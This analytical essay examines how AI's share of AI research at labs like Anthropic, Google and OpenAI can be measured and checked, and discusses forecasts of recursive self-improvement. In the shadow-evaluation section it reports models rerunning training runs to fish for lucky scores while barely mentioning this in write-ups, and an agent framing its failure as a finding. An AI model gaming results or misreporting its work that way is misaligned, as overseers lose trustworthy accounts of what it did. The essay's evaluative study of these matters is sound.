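| Compute for experiments | Estimates of its share of all research compute | Spending by area of research, over time |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Nothing on spending | Spending by area of research, over time |
| Total research spending | Estimates of the compute part for several laboratories | Annual totals, with an index of prices |
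| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, by method and coverage | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| AI's direct contribution | Benchmark results on scales that don't match | The share of technical advances that AI produced |

The price index is included because subtracting growth in prices from growth in total spending gives a second estimate of the growth in research effort. No standard index works for this, since the price of compute falls quickly and wages don't.

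The spending rows are only as good as managers' judgment of what AI labour is worth. The last row avoids this by measuring results, but the laboratory must then decide what counts as an advance and who made it. For each change that enters the training recipe, it could log who proposed the idea, who tested it and how much training compute it saves. Weighting each change by its savings would partly solve the problem of small advances. Suppose AI found eight improvements that each cut training compute by 1%, and people found two that each cut it by 20%. AI would have produced 80% of the advances by simple count, but only about 15% when they are weighted by compounded savings.

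Even that number would need a breakdown by type of advance, because a single percentage would hide where AI was contributing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new network architectures, where results are harder to check. If AI produced nearly all the advances of the first kind and none of the second, the laboratory's progress might speed up only until the easy gains ran out.

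They also want to know how well AI does on real problems in training language models, which requires an experiment comparing the results of spending on AI alone, on people alone and on mixtures of the two.

### Taking the AI away

The methods so far record what happens when people have AI, but not what would have happened without it. Contribution to progress, the share that matters most for speed, is defined by comparing the two. A randomised trial assigns people at random to work with or without AI, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else.

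The simplest design randomises tasks. Developers list their upcoming jobs, and a coin toss decides for each one whether they may use AI. The uplift, u, is the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, and AI's contribution is 1 − 1/u. METR ran an influential trial with experienced open-source developers in 2025, and announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design of these experiments. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. If AI alone did best, that would suggest it could take over the task entirely. If people working with AI did best, people would still be adding something, though what they add depends on the rules for working together.

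Such trials need many tasks because task lengths can range from minutes to days. Suppose a typical task is nearly three times longer or shorter than the median task. An experimenter then needs about 470 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of 1.2 times, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If tasks average four hours without AI and staff cost $100 an hour, staff time alone would cost about $345,000. Detecting a doubling of speed takes only about 33 tasks in each group. Experimenters must also recruit people with the right skills and report their skill levels, since novices and experts may gain very different amounts from the same tool.

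Randomising individual tasks doesn't measure how much AI speeds up whole projects. If a researcher finishes an experiment in half the time but then waits for chips, the project doesn't take half as long. To measure the effect on projects, a laboratory would have to withhold AI from whole teams for months, and few laboratories have enough similar teams for a fair comparison. The trial would also reduce the laboratory's research output, and the loss grows with AI's contribution. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and a tenth of them go without it, the laboratory loses 5% of its output for as long as the trial lasts. If AI quadruples their productivity, the loss is 7.5%.

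Developers also become less willing to take part in trials, and those who do may leave out jobs they don't want to do without AI. Suppose AI makes half of the work (in pre-AI hours) four times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, for an overall uplift of about 1.85. If developers enter only jobs from the second half, the measured uplift will be 1.2, and AI's estimated contribution will be 17% instead of 46%.

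The comparison can also overstate AI's contribution. People who haven't written code by hand for a year will be slow at it, so the group without AI will do worse than the same people would have done in 2023. Some tasks have no sensible comparison, because nobody would attempt them without AI. And when one person supervises several agents at once, the time spent on any single task is hard to define.

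A trial could withhold only the newest model instead of all AI. Researchers who would refuse to work without AI might well accept the previous model for a few weeks. This is close to what Cunningham and colleagues ask for, a randomised trial of the productivity that comes from extra capability. If five successive models each made people 10% more productive than the one before, people would end up about 1.6 times as productive. That calculation assumes the work stays the same, which becomes less true with each model added. However, whether the loop is getting stronger depends on the gain from one model to the next, which a new trial at each release would measure.

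Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, to find out how well one can substitute for the other. They concede that this is expensive, and offer two cheaper alternatives. In one, AI labour replaces human labour in the experiment. In the other, managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager answered 10%, 30% and 100%, researchers and chips would each be of limited use without the other, and a large supply of AI labour wouldn't speed up progress much without more chips. The survey would only collect managers' opinions, but it could be done in an afternoon.

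### Who could check the figures

Nearly every method above depends on data that only the laboratory holds, so outsiders can interpret the same public facts very differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026. It describes how some observers see researchers' use of AI as the early stages of the feedback loop that Good had in mind, while others see AI as a tool in a process that people drive.

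The situation had not improved much by October. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting, from frontier laboratories to leading hardware vendors, on the share of research that AI automates, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Several laboratories do report that AI writes most of their new code, but code is the least informative of the measures discussed so far. Anthropic had published its index in September. The index is useful, but it isn't systematic reporting, because it is one company's voluntary figure, produced by a method the company designed itself.

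Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including those in its post. It says their access to internal processes, systems and data will be comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the access as comparable to what employees get, which may not be the same. She also reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. Anthropic's scheme was still a plan as of mid-September, and its value will depend on what the evaluators may publish when they disagree with the company.

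An evaluator could check the ratings behind Anthropic's index with little work by picking 400 of the roughly 15,000 tasks at random and rating them afresh. The resulting estimate of the AL4 share would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious bias in the original ratings. AI also leaves more detailed logs of its work than people do, as Chan and colleagues point out, so an evaluator can see what the AI did on a task. It would be harder to check whether the 15,000 tasks were a fair sample of all the work at the company, because the evaluator would need to talk to staff about work that was never recorded.

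Governments could also require reports. California already requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but a company can comply without disclosing the share. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public, because competitors could learn a lot about a company's strategy from a breakdown of its compute. IFP, an American think tank, wants companies to publish information on automation and Congress to legislate for transparency about the risks. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would need the expertise to interpret such reports.

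Outside checks matter because a company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its figure. A high share helps sell the product, since a model that helps build its successor can presumably help a customer with ordinary software. It also attracts researchers and investors. But Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that evidence of AI outperforming people could make the public worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

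Companies' own safety rules give them another reason to understate AI's contribution. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security measures for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A company that reports a large contribution from AI may therefore commit itself to expensive precautions, or at least have to explain why it hasn't taken them.

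A company can respond to these pressures with accurate figures. It can tell customers how much of its research AI collaborates on, and tell regulators how much AI does with no human involvement. Anthropic published figures for several levels of AI involvement together, which makes that kind of selection harder. An embedded evaluator could insist that other companies do the same and fix the weights before anyone knows the result.

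## Is the share rising?

Every public series on AI's share of the work has risen, most of them steeply. Most of the series come from Anthropic, which has published figures on code and on how much its staff use Claude, and in September 2026 added an index of its research work as a whole. Some of the figures below come from press reports. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports a 2025 staff survey, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers polls that METR used in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026.

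| Series | What it counts | Earlier value | Later value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, AL4 or above | Research work that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Mint |
| Anthropic's index, AL3 or above | Research work that Claude collaborates on or leads | – | Over 90% (August 2026) | Raj |
| Anthropic's index, AL5 | Research work that Claude does autonomously | – | None (August 2026) | Raj |
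| Code at Anthropic | Lines merged into production that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Code at Google | New code that AI generated | 25% (October 2024) | 50%, then 75% | Google |
| Use of Claude by Anthropic staff | Staff's estimate of the part of their work in which they use it | 28% (2024) | 60% (2025) | PYMNTS |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff | Staff's estimate of their output with AI, as a multiple of their output without it | 4 times (March 2026) | About 12 times (autumn 2026) | Anthropic; The Indian Express |
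| Coding agents at OpenAI | Share of research compute | Level not public | 100 times the level of six months before (July 2026) | OpenAI |

The table has no row for Meta, xAI or any Chinese laboratory. Musk said in March that each xAI model builds the next, but he gave no number. OpenAI's "research intern" describes what a system can do, without a figure for how much of the work it does. Anthropic has argued that other laboratories could publish comparable measurements regularly, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

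### Anthropic's index

Anthropic presents the index as a measure of "the extent to which AI is building the next version of itself". It released the index with two other measurements, of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. Mint reports that Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to publish the figures regularly.

The company sampled about 15,000 tasks, in 542 categories, from Slack and other internal records, and Claude models rated them. The published figure is the share of the work at or above a given level on Epoch AI's scale.

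By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the research in August was at AL3 or above. Ghaffary describes this as the portion on which Claude collaborates with staff, but it also includes the work that Claude leads. Without that work, collaboration covers between 64% and 74% of the research, so it is still the usual arrangement at Anthropic.

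None of the work at Anthropic reached AL5. As Mint describes this level, the system would have to identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. If a company's rules require someone to approve every deployment, its AL5 share will stay at zero however capable the model becomes. Anthropic's zero therefore shows that people are still involved in all of the work, but not how often they are needed.

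With 15,000 tasks picked at random, the margin of error on the 26% would be under one percentage point. The choice of which tasks to count matters much more, because a list drawn up in July can include jobs that nobody would have attempted in February. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory's July records hold 1,000 hours of the kinds of work it was already doing in February, plus 200 hours of new work, all of which AI leads. If AI leads 26% of the total 1,200 hours, that is 312 hours, including the 200 hours of new work. Counting only the kinds of work done in February, AI would lead 112 hours out of 1,000, or 11%. That is still a large rise from under 1%, but less than half as large as the rise to 26%.

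The index can also move because the company changes what it works on. Suppose AI leads half of all engineering tasks and a tenth of all research tasks. If engineering makes up 40% of the work and research the rest, the index is 26%. If engineering grows to 60%, the index rises to 34%, even though AI has not improved. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the industry coordinates on pacing frontier development. Readers of later editions will need the results by category to distinguish changes in Claude from changes in Anthropic's priorities.

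### Claude as the rater

Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in measurements of this kind: there is no standard method, and it is risky to use AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. A model may rate the work of its own family too generously, and its rating is based only on what was written down. If a researcher spends two days working out what to try and then types a two-line request, the record consists of a high-level prompt followed by a great deal of work from Claude, which is almost the definition of AL4.

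The estimate could also understate AI's share of the work. People use Slack to talk to each other, so two engineers arguing about a task may leave more messages there than an agent that finishes one without discussion. A model that has learned to be modest with users might also credit a person with an idea the model produced.

The rater placed under 1% of February's work at AL4, so it can't have wrongly promoted more than 1% of that work to AL4. If Anthropic used the same rater and standard for August, and the rater made mistakes equally often, wrong promotions would explain at most about one point of the 26.

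The second condition is doubtful, because borderline cases have probably become more common. Much of the work in February may have been nowhere near the line between "collaborates" and "leads". By August more than 90% of it was either just below the line or above it. Suppose that 15% of the August work truly belonged at AL4 and 75% at AL3, and that the rater's only mistake was to promote 15% of the AL3 work, the hardest cases, to AL4. The index would then be 26% instead of 15%. With a bias of that size, the share would still have risen since February, but the index would overstate its August level.

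Some of Anthropic's other evidence depends less on a rater's judgment. In the 2025 study, the number of consecutive actions that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, completed without human input rose from roughly 10 to 21, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic also found that its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often over the year to mid-2026, including on the most open-ended tasks. We would expect both trends if people were moving from directing Claude closely to supervising it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but a Claude model again judged the results.

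### Where a line through two points leads

Forecasters have begun to extrapolate from the index. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd infers from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

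The projected share depends heavily on which curve one draws. If February's value was exactly 1%, a straight line through that and August's 26% reaches 51% in February 2027. Exponential growth at the same pace would multiply the share by 26 again and give 676%, which is impossible. Quantities that start near zero and can't exceed 100% often follow an S-shaped curve. In the standard one, the logistic curve, the ratio of AI-led work to other work grows by a constant factor over equal periods. That ratio rose from about 0.01 in February to 0.35 in August. Growth by the same factor over the next six months would put the share at 92% in February 2027.

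There is a decent argument that the share will follow an S-curve. If models fall just short on many tasks, a modest improvement would let AI do a lot of them at once, and the share would climb quickly until only the difficult tasks remained. But those tasks may be different in kind. If they are mostly choosing what to study and deciding which results to trust, progress on the easier tasks is a poor guide to when AI will lead them.

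The second half of Todd's forecast has a weaker basis than the first. Nearly full automation would mean that much of the work had reached AL5, and the AL5 figure for August was zero. The trend in AL4 doesn't show when work will reach AL5. Work that AI leads and a person supervises may stay that way for years, either because the AI still makes serious mistakes or because the company wants someone to be responsible.

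### Code at Anthropic and Google

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before the company released a research preview of Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude's share was more than 80%. These figures count lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

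Anthropic regards the 80% figure as conservative because its tracing has gaps and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Excluding those generated lines can raise Claude's share noticeably. For example, if Claude wrote 820 of every 1,000 lines, other software 100 and people 80, Claude's share would be 82% of all lines but 91% of the lines written by Claude or a person.

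These figures don't measure the change in how much code people write themselves. Merged code per engineer had risen about eightfold since 2024, so if Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the old total. At 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the old total. Some of the extra code may also have little value. A July note by METR (2026) lists as one possibility that researchers produce code with no research value, for instance because "vibe coding" (letting a model write code from loose instructions) is fun.

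Claude's share of merged code also has little room left to rise. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes Claude as writing a "large majority" of merged code, which could mean 80% or 95%. From 80%, the share can rise by at most 20 percentage points, however much more of the work Claude takes over. The measure was informative in 2025, when the share was climbing from almost nothing, but it is now close to useless for detecting change from month to month.

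Tom's Hardware cautions that all the figures in Anthropic's June piece are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after the company filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has an interest in showing that its product works. That doesn't make the figures false, but an investor would want them audited.

Google's first figure came in October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated about a quarter of the company's new code. Google later reported 50% and then 75%. The figures count code that AI generates and engineers then review and accept. They cover the whole company, which also makes a search engine, maps, an advertising system and phone software, so most of the code probably has nothing to do with building the next Gemini model. The AI's role has also changed over time. In 2024, AI-generated code often came from autocompletion, in which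 a model finishes a line that an engineer has begun. An engineer who accepts ten such suggestions has still decided what the ten lines should do. An agent that writes the same ten lines from a one-sentence request has taken over more of the work, but both cases count as ten lines of AI-generated code.

Google and Anthropic count different code, in different businesses, and use different methods to decide what AI wrote, so their figures of 75% and 80% don't show that Google is five points behind.

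Comparing either figure with Anthropic's index is even harder, because the code share depends on who wrote the lines, while the index depends on who was in charge and also covers work that involves no code. A function that Claude wrote under close direction counts in full towards the code share but does not reach AL4. In May 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, while the AL4 share was presumably still rising from 1% towards 26%.

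### What staff report

In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Even work at AL1 would count as using Claude. The increase could also come partly from new work, since Anthropic's summary of the research mentions staff taking on tasks they had previously neglected.

The same people estimated that Claude made them about 50% more productive on average, up from 20% the year before. Estimates in later polls were much larger, starting with the median productivity gain of about 4 times among 130 research staff in March 2026. By autumn, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated an average gain of about 12 times, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

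The formula 1 − 1/u turns these answers into a share.

| When | Uplift that staff report | AI's implied contribution to their output |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.2 times | 17% |
| 2025 | 1.5 times | 33% |
| March 2026 | 4 times | 75% |
| Mid-2026 | About 6 times | 83% |
| Autumn 2026 | About 12 times | 92% |

This is the longest series available for one laboratory, and also the least reliable. The questions and respondents changed between polls. The autumn figure comes from informal Slack polls, and people with access to the newest internal model may well be those who gain most from it. Anthropic believes the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4 times, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

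In its August Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research as a whole significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. That would put AI's contribution to the pace of research below 50%, while the gains staff were reporting in their own output at the time imply a contribution of 75% or more.

### The closest thing to an outside check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, set out to measure how much faster Anthropic is progressing and how much of that is due to AI. Its headline result is therefore a speed rather than a share. But METR saw most of the information an outsider would need to track the share over time. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave METR figures over time on code and on spending on AI agents, internal surveys by team, and documents about autonomous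 research contributions by AI. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

The public can't use that material. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers go faster. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

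What remains in the public version is consistent with the index. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both statements fit a lab where AI collaborates on most of the work, leads about a quarter of it and does none of it alone. But METR's information on this point came from Anthropic's staff, so it supports the index less strongly than an independent count would.

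Nobody outside the laboratories appears to have published such a count. A January 2026 CSET review described the field as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Releases since then have been more detailed but are still voluntary. The rise is hard to doubt, since it appears at three companies and under definitions as different as lines of code, research compute and staff opinion, but the level depends on the definition used.

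## Which parts of the work do people still do?

If AI does 90% of the work on a successor, the value of that share depends on what people do in the other 10%. If they only approve routine changes, the laboratory could hand that work to AI by changing its rules. If they choose which ideas to test, handing over that choice could lower the share of projects that succeed. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 projects a year and one in four succeeds, which gives it five useful results. If AI lets it run 40 projects but also chooses them, and only one in eight succeeds, the laboratory still gets five useful results but uses twice as many chips.

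Researchers call the ability to make these choices well "research taste" or judgement. It covers picking a problem, designing experiments that could settle it, interpreting the results and dropping an approach that isn't working. Anthropic thinks people are better at this than AI for now.

### Two unpublished papers

Most tests of AI on research give a model a number to improve and score the result automatically, which leaves out research where nobody knows in advance what success looks like. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that got in.

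Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central research question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not have learned the answer in training or found it online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

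They did this with two papers. The first was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about a detector to accompany a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when new data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

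The researchers gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and direct other agents. Each agent had its own computer, web access, $3,000 of API credits (to pay for running the model) and separate credits for chips. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The agents had five days, and the researchers added a sixth when both submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject".

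The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented machines that kept crashing and put together complete papers. The only technical fault people had to repair was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of 11 colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled the original authors' early approaches.

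The agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work. The detector agent considered and discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, which were too weak to show whether an idea was any good.

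The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though each had more than half of its API budget left at the end. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have had grounds to reject them without review for that alone.

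Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software, in case OpenClaw had caused the earlier failure. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real-world dataset to work with. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate. Its paper again contained no new contribution.

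With only two questions, agents that could answer half of all such questions well enough would still fail both in one test out of four. By the usual statistical standard, failing both rules out only a success rate above about 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have encouraged the detector agent to present its failure as a finding.

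The test also lacks a human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing power, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use what they had, and that the reviewers objected to how the agents chose experiments and data rather than to how many experiments they ran. That is a good explanation of why these two papers failed, but we still don't know what a capable person would have managed in six days.

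Epoch AI found a similar weakness with a numerically scored test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how agents, each with 3,000 hours of chip time, tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved none, though this may understate what the model can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

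Both models also reran nearly identical training runs to get higher scores by chance. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its write-up. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating and found no significant amount. A laboratory can't rely on that finding, so people still have to check the results.

Newer models still couldn't match the paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, remains a bottleneck. But this test used only one paper, and the two shadow evaluations also covered very few cases.

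### How Anthropic scored its tests

Anthropic's evidence looks more favourable, but its three main tests differ a lot in how they were scored and in how much judgement they require.

The training-code task has the most objective scoring, because a clock measures the result and every model gets the same task. Claude's average speedup on it rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. But the task is also well suited to trial and error, because the goal is fixed, each attempt uses few resources and the score comes back quickly. The two research questions above had none of these features.

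A Claude judge produced the 76% success rate for Claude on the most open-ended coding tasks, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic calls a task open-ended when the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Its example is the search for the setting that was crashing training jobs, where anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. It is harder to tell whether a paper has made a real contribution, so Claude could succeed at three quarters of Anthropic's open-ended tasks and still fail at both questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

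The next-step test comes closest to measuring judgement. In it, a Claude judge compared models' suggestions with the detours that researchers had taken. Mythos Preview scored 64% in April 2026, up from 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. With 129 moments, each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

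The models' 64% win rate applies only to moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. We don't know how often researchers choose badly. If these rates hold, the models would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time, which seems unlikely at a leading laboratory.

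The 20% figure is some evidence that the judge didn't simply favour anything Claude wrote, since such a judge would have favoured Claude at those moments too. Hindsight is a harder problem, because the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour. A fairer test would be to pick moments at random, try both the researcher's choice and the model's suggestion, and compare the results. This would be much more expensive, because each comparison would need a second set of experiments.

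### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's September 2026 claim is modest because OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks of up to a few days. The system doesn't have to choose the tasks itself.

OpenAI supported the claim with a range of measurements, most of them about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that time. These figures show that researchers find agents worth running, but not that an agent can do an intern's job.

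OpenAI's data on completed tasks bears more directly on the claim. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the definition, since human interns also need direction and help. However, eight hours is only one working day, and the definition extends to tasks of a few days. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have removed some of the work that requires the most judgement.

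In November, OpenAI reported that the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By kind of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

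Code for serving models has the lowest rate of the six, even though it is engineering, so these results don't fit a simple split in which AI has taken over the engineering and people keep the thinking. However, TechRadar also reports that AI is still weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can need a lot of correction.

Ramez Naam, in a guest post for the blog Noahpinion, drew a sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's September chart. Agents at OpenAI completed only 86% of tasks without help even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, both for January to July and for July alone. Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks in METR's benchmark. Naam estimated from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that it should achieve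 the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as the tasks inside OpenAI.

Naam argues that an AI working alone would have to complete a long series of such tasks. If a project had ten short steps and a failure at any of them ruined it, an AI that succeeded at each step 86% of the time would finish the project only 22% of the time. The odds are better in real projects, because an agent can sometimes notice and fix a mistake. But noticing mistakes was one of the things the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

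Naam concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Nobody can step in during a benchmark, but a researcher may step in to save time or because the plan has changed, and the agent then doesn't count as having worked alone. His 80% threshold also matters, because an agent can improve a lot on long tasks while its reliability on short ones barely changes. By October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so they were probably succeeding half the time on tasks of around two hours. METR put the corresponding figure for Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on its benchmark. These figures are for different companies' models, but they also suggest that benchmark tasks are several times easier for AI than laboratory work. So his threshold doesn't fully explain the gap he describes. But his reading leaves out the improvement since March, which is just as real.

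### Is judgement the next skill to fall?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. On this view, people still have the advantage in judgement because models aren't good enough yet, as was the case with coding a few years ago.

The best evidence for this view is *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models design experiments. The model under test plans the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, does the coding. A model that gets as far as an expert with half the computing power is scored as having twice the expert's taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight research problems and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it got more than twice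 as much out of each experiment as the experts did. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

That is a serious problem for the view that models can't learn from a limited number of experiments. But the pace of improvement depends on how it is measured. Measured by models' final results, progress shows no acceleration, and the doubling time is 14.6 months. One possible explanation is that the experts' own progress slows towards the end of a task, so a slightly better result would equal a lot of extra computing by an expert. Each run had at most 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip, which is tiny by the standards of a frontier laboratory. And Sherburn chose the problems, so the models didn't have to decide what was worth studying.

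People who take the opposite view think that AI improves quickly wherever a program can check the answer, because training can then reward success millions of times. Choosing a question, noticing a dead end and learning from a few very expensive runs offer much less to train on. A model can rewrite a piece of code and time it hundreds of times in a day, while a laboratory waits months to find out whether it made the right choices for a large training run, and makes few such choices in a year. Small-scale tests are an imperfect substitute for large runs. Anthropic's agents devised a method for supervising stronger models, but it did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

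So far, tests of how well models choose what to study support this view. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Experts score about 77%. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

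The TASTE result may reflect how hard research proposals are to judge as much as how well the models judge them. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 77% after Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements and then kept only clear-cut cases that the researchers felt sure about. Even then, the answer counted as right is the one researchers prefer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which worked. If experts disagree this much, a laboratory will struggle to train a model on their opinions, but it is also easier for a model to match the average expert.

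Much depends on whether AI can judge research well enough to provide the missing training signal. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers in their experiment correctly rejected two weak papers, though a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. If the reviewers can also recognise strong papers, a laboratory could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers by reinforcement learning. Giving them a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers would be an easy way to test whether they can.

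So far, the tests measure only part of what "judgement" covers. The best model can probably match experts at planning small experiments on a problem someone else has chosen. No test here shows a model matching experts at choosing the problem, and in the shadow evaluations the agents were poor at abandoning a failed approach. Those agents used older models than Opus 5.5, so a rerun might go better.

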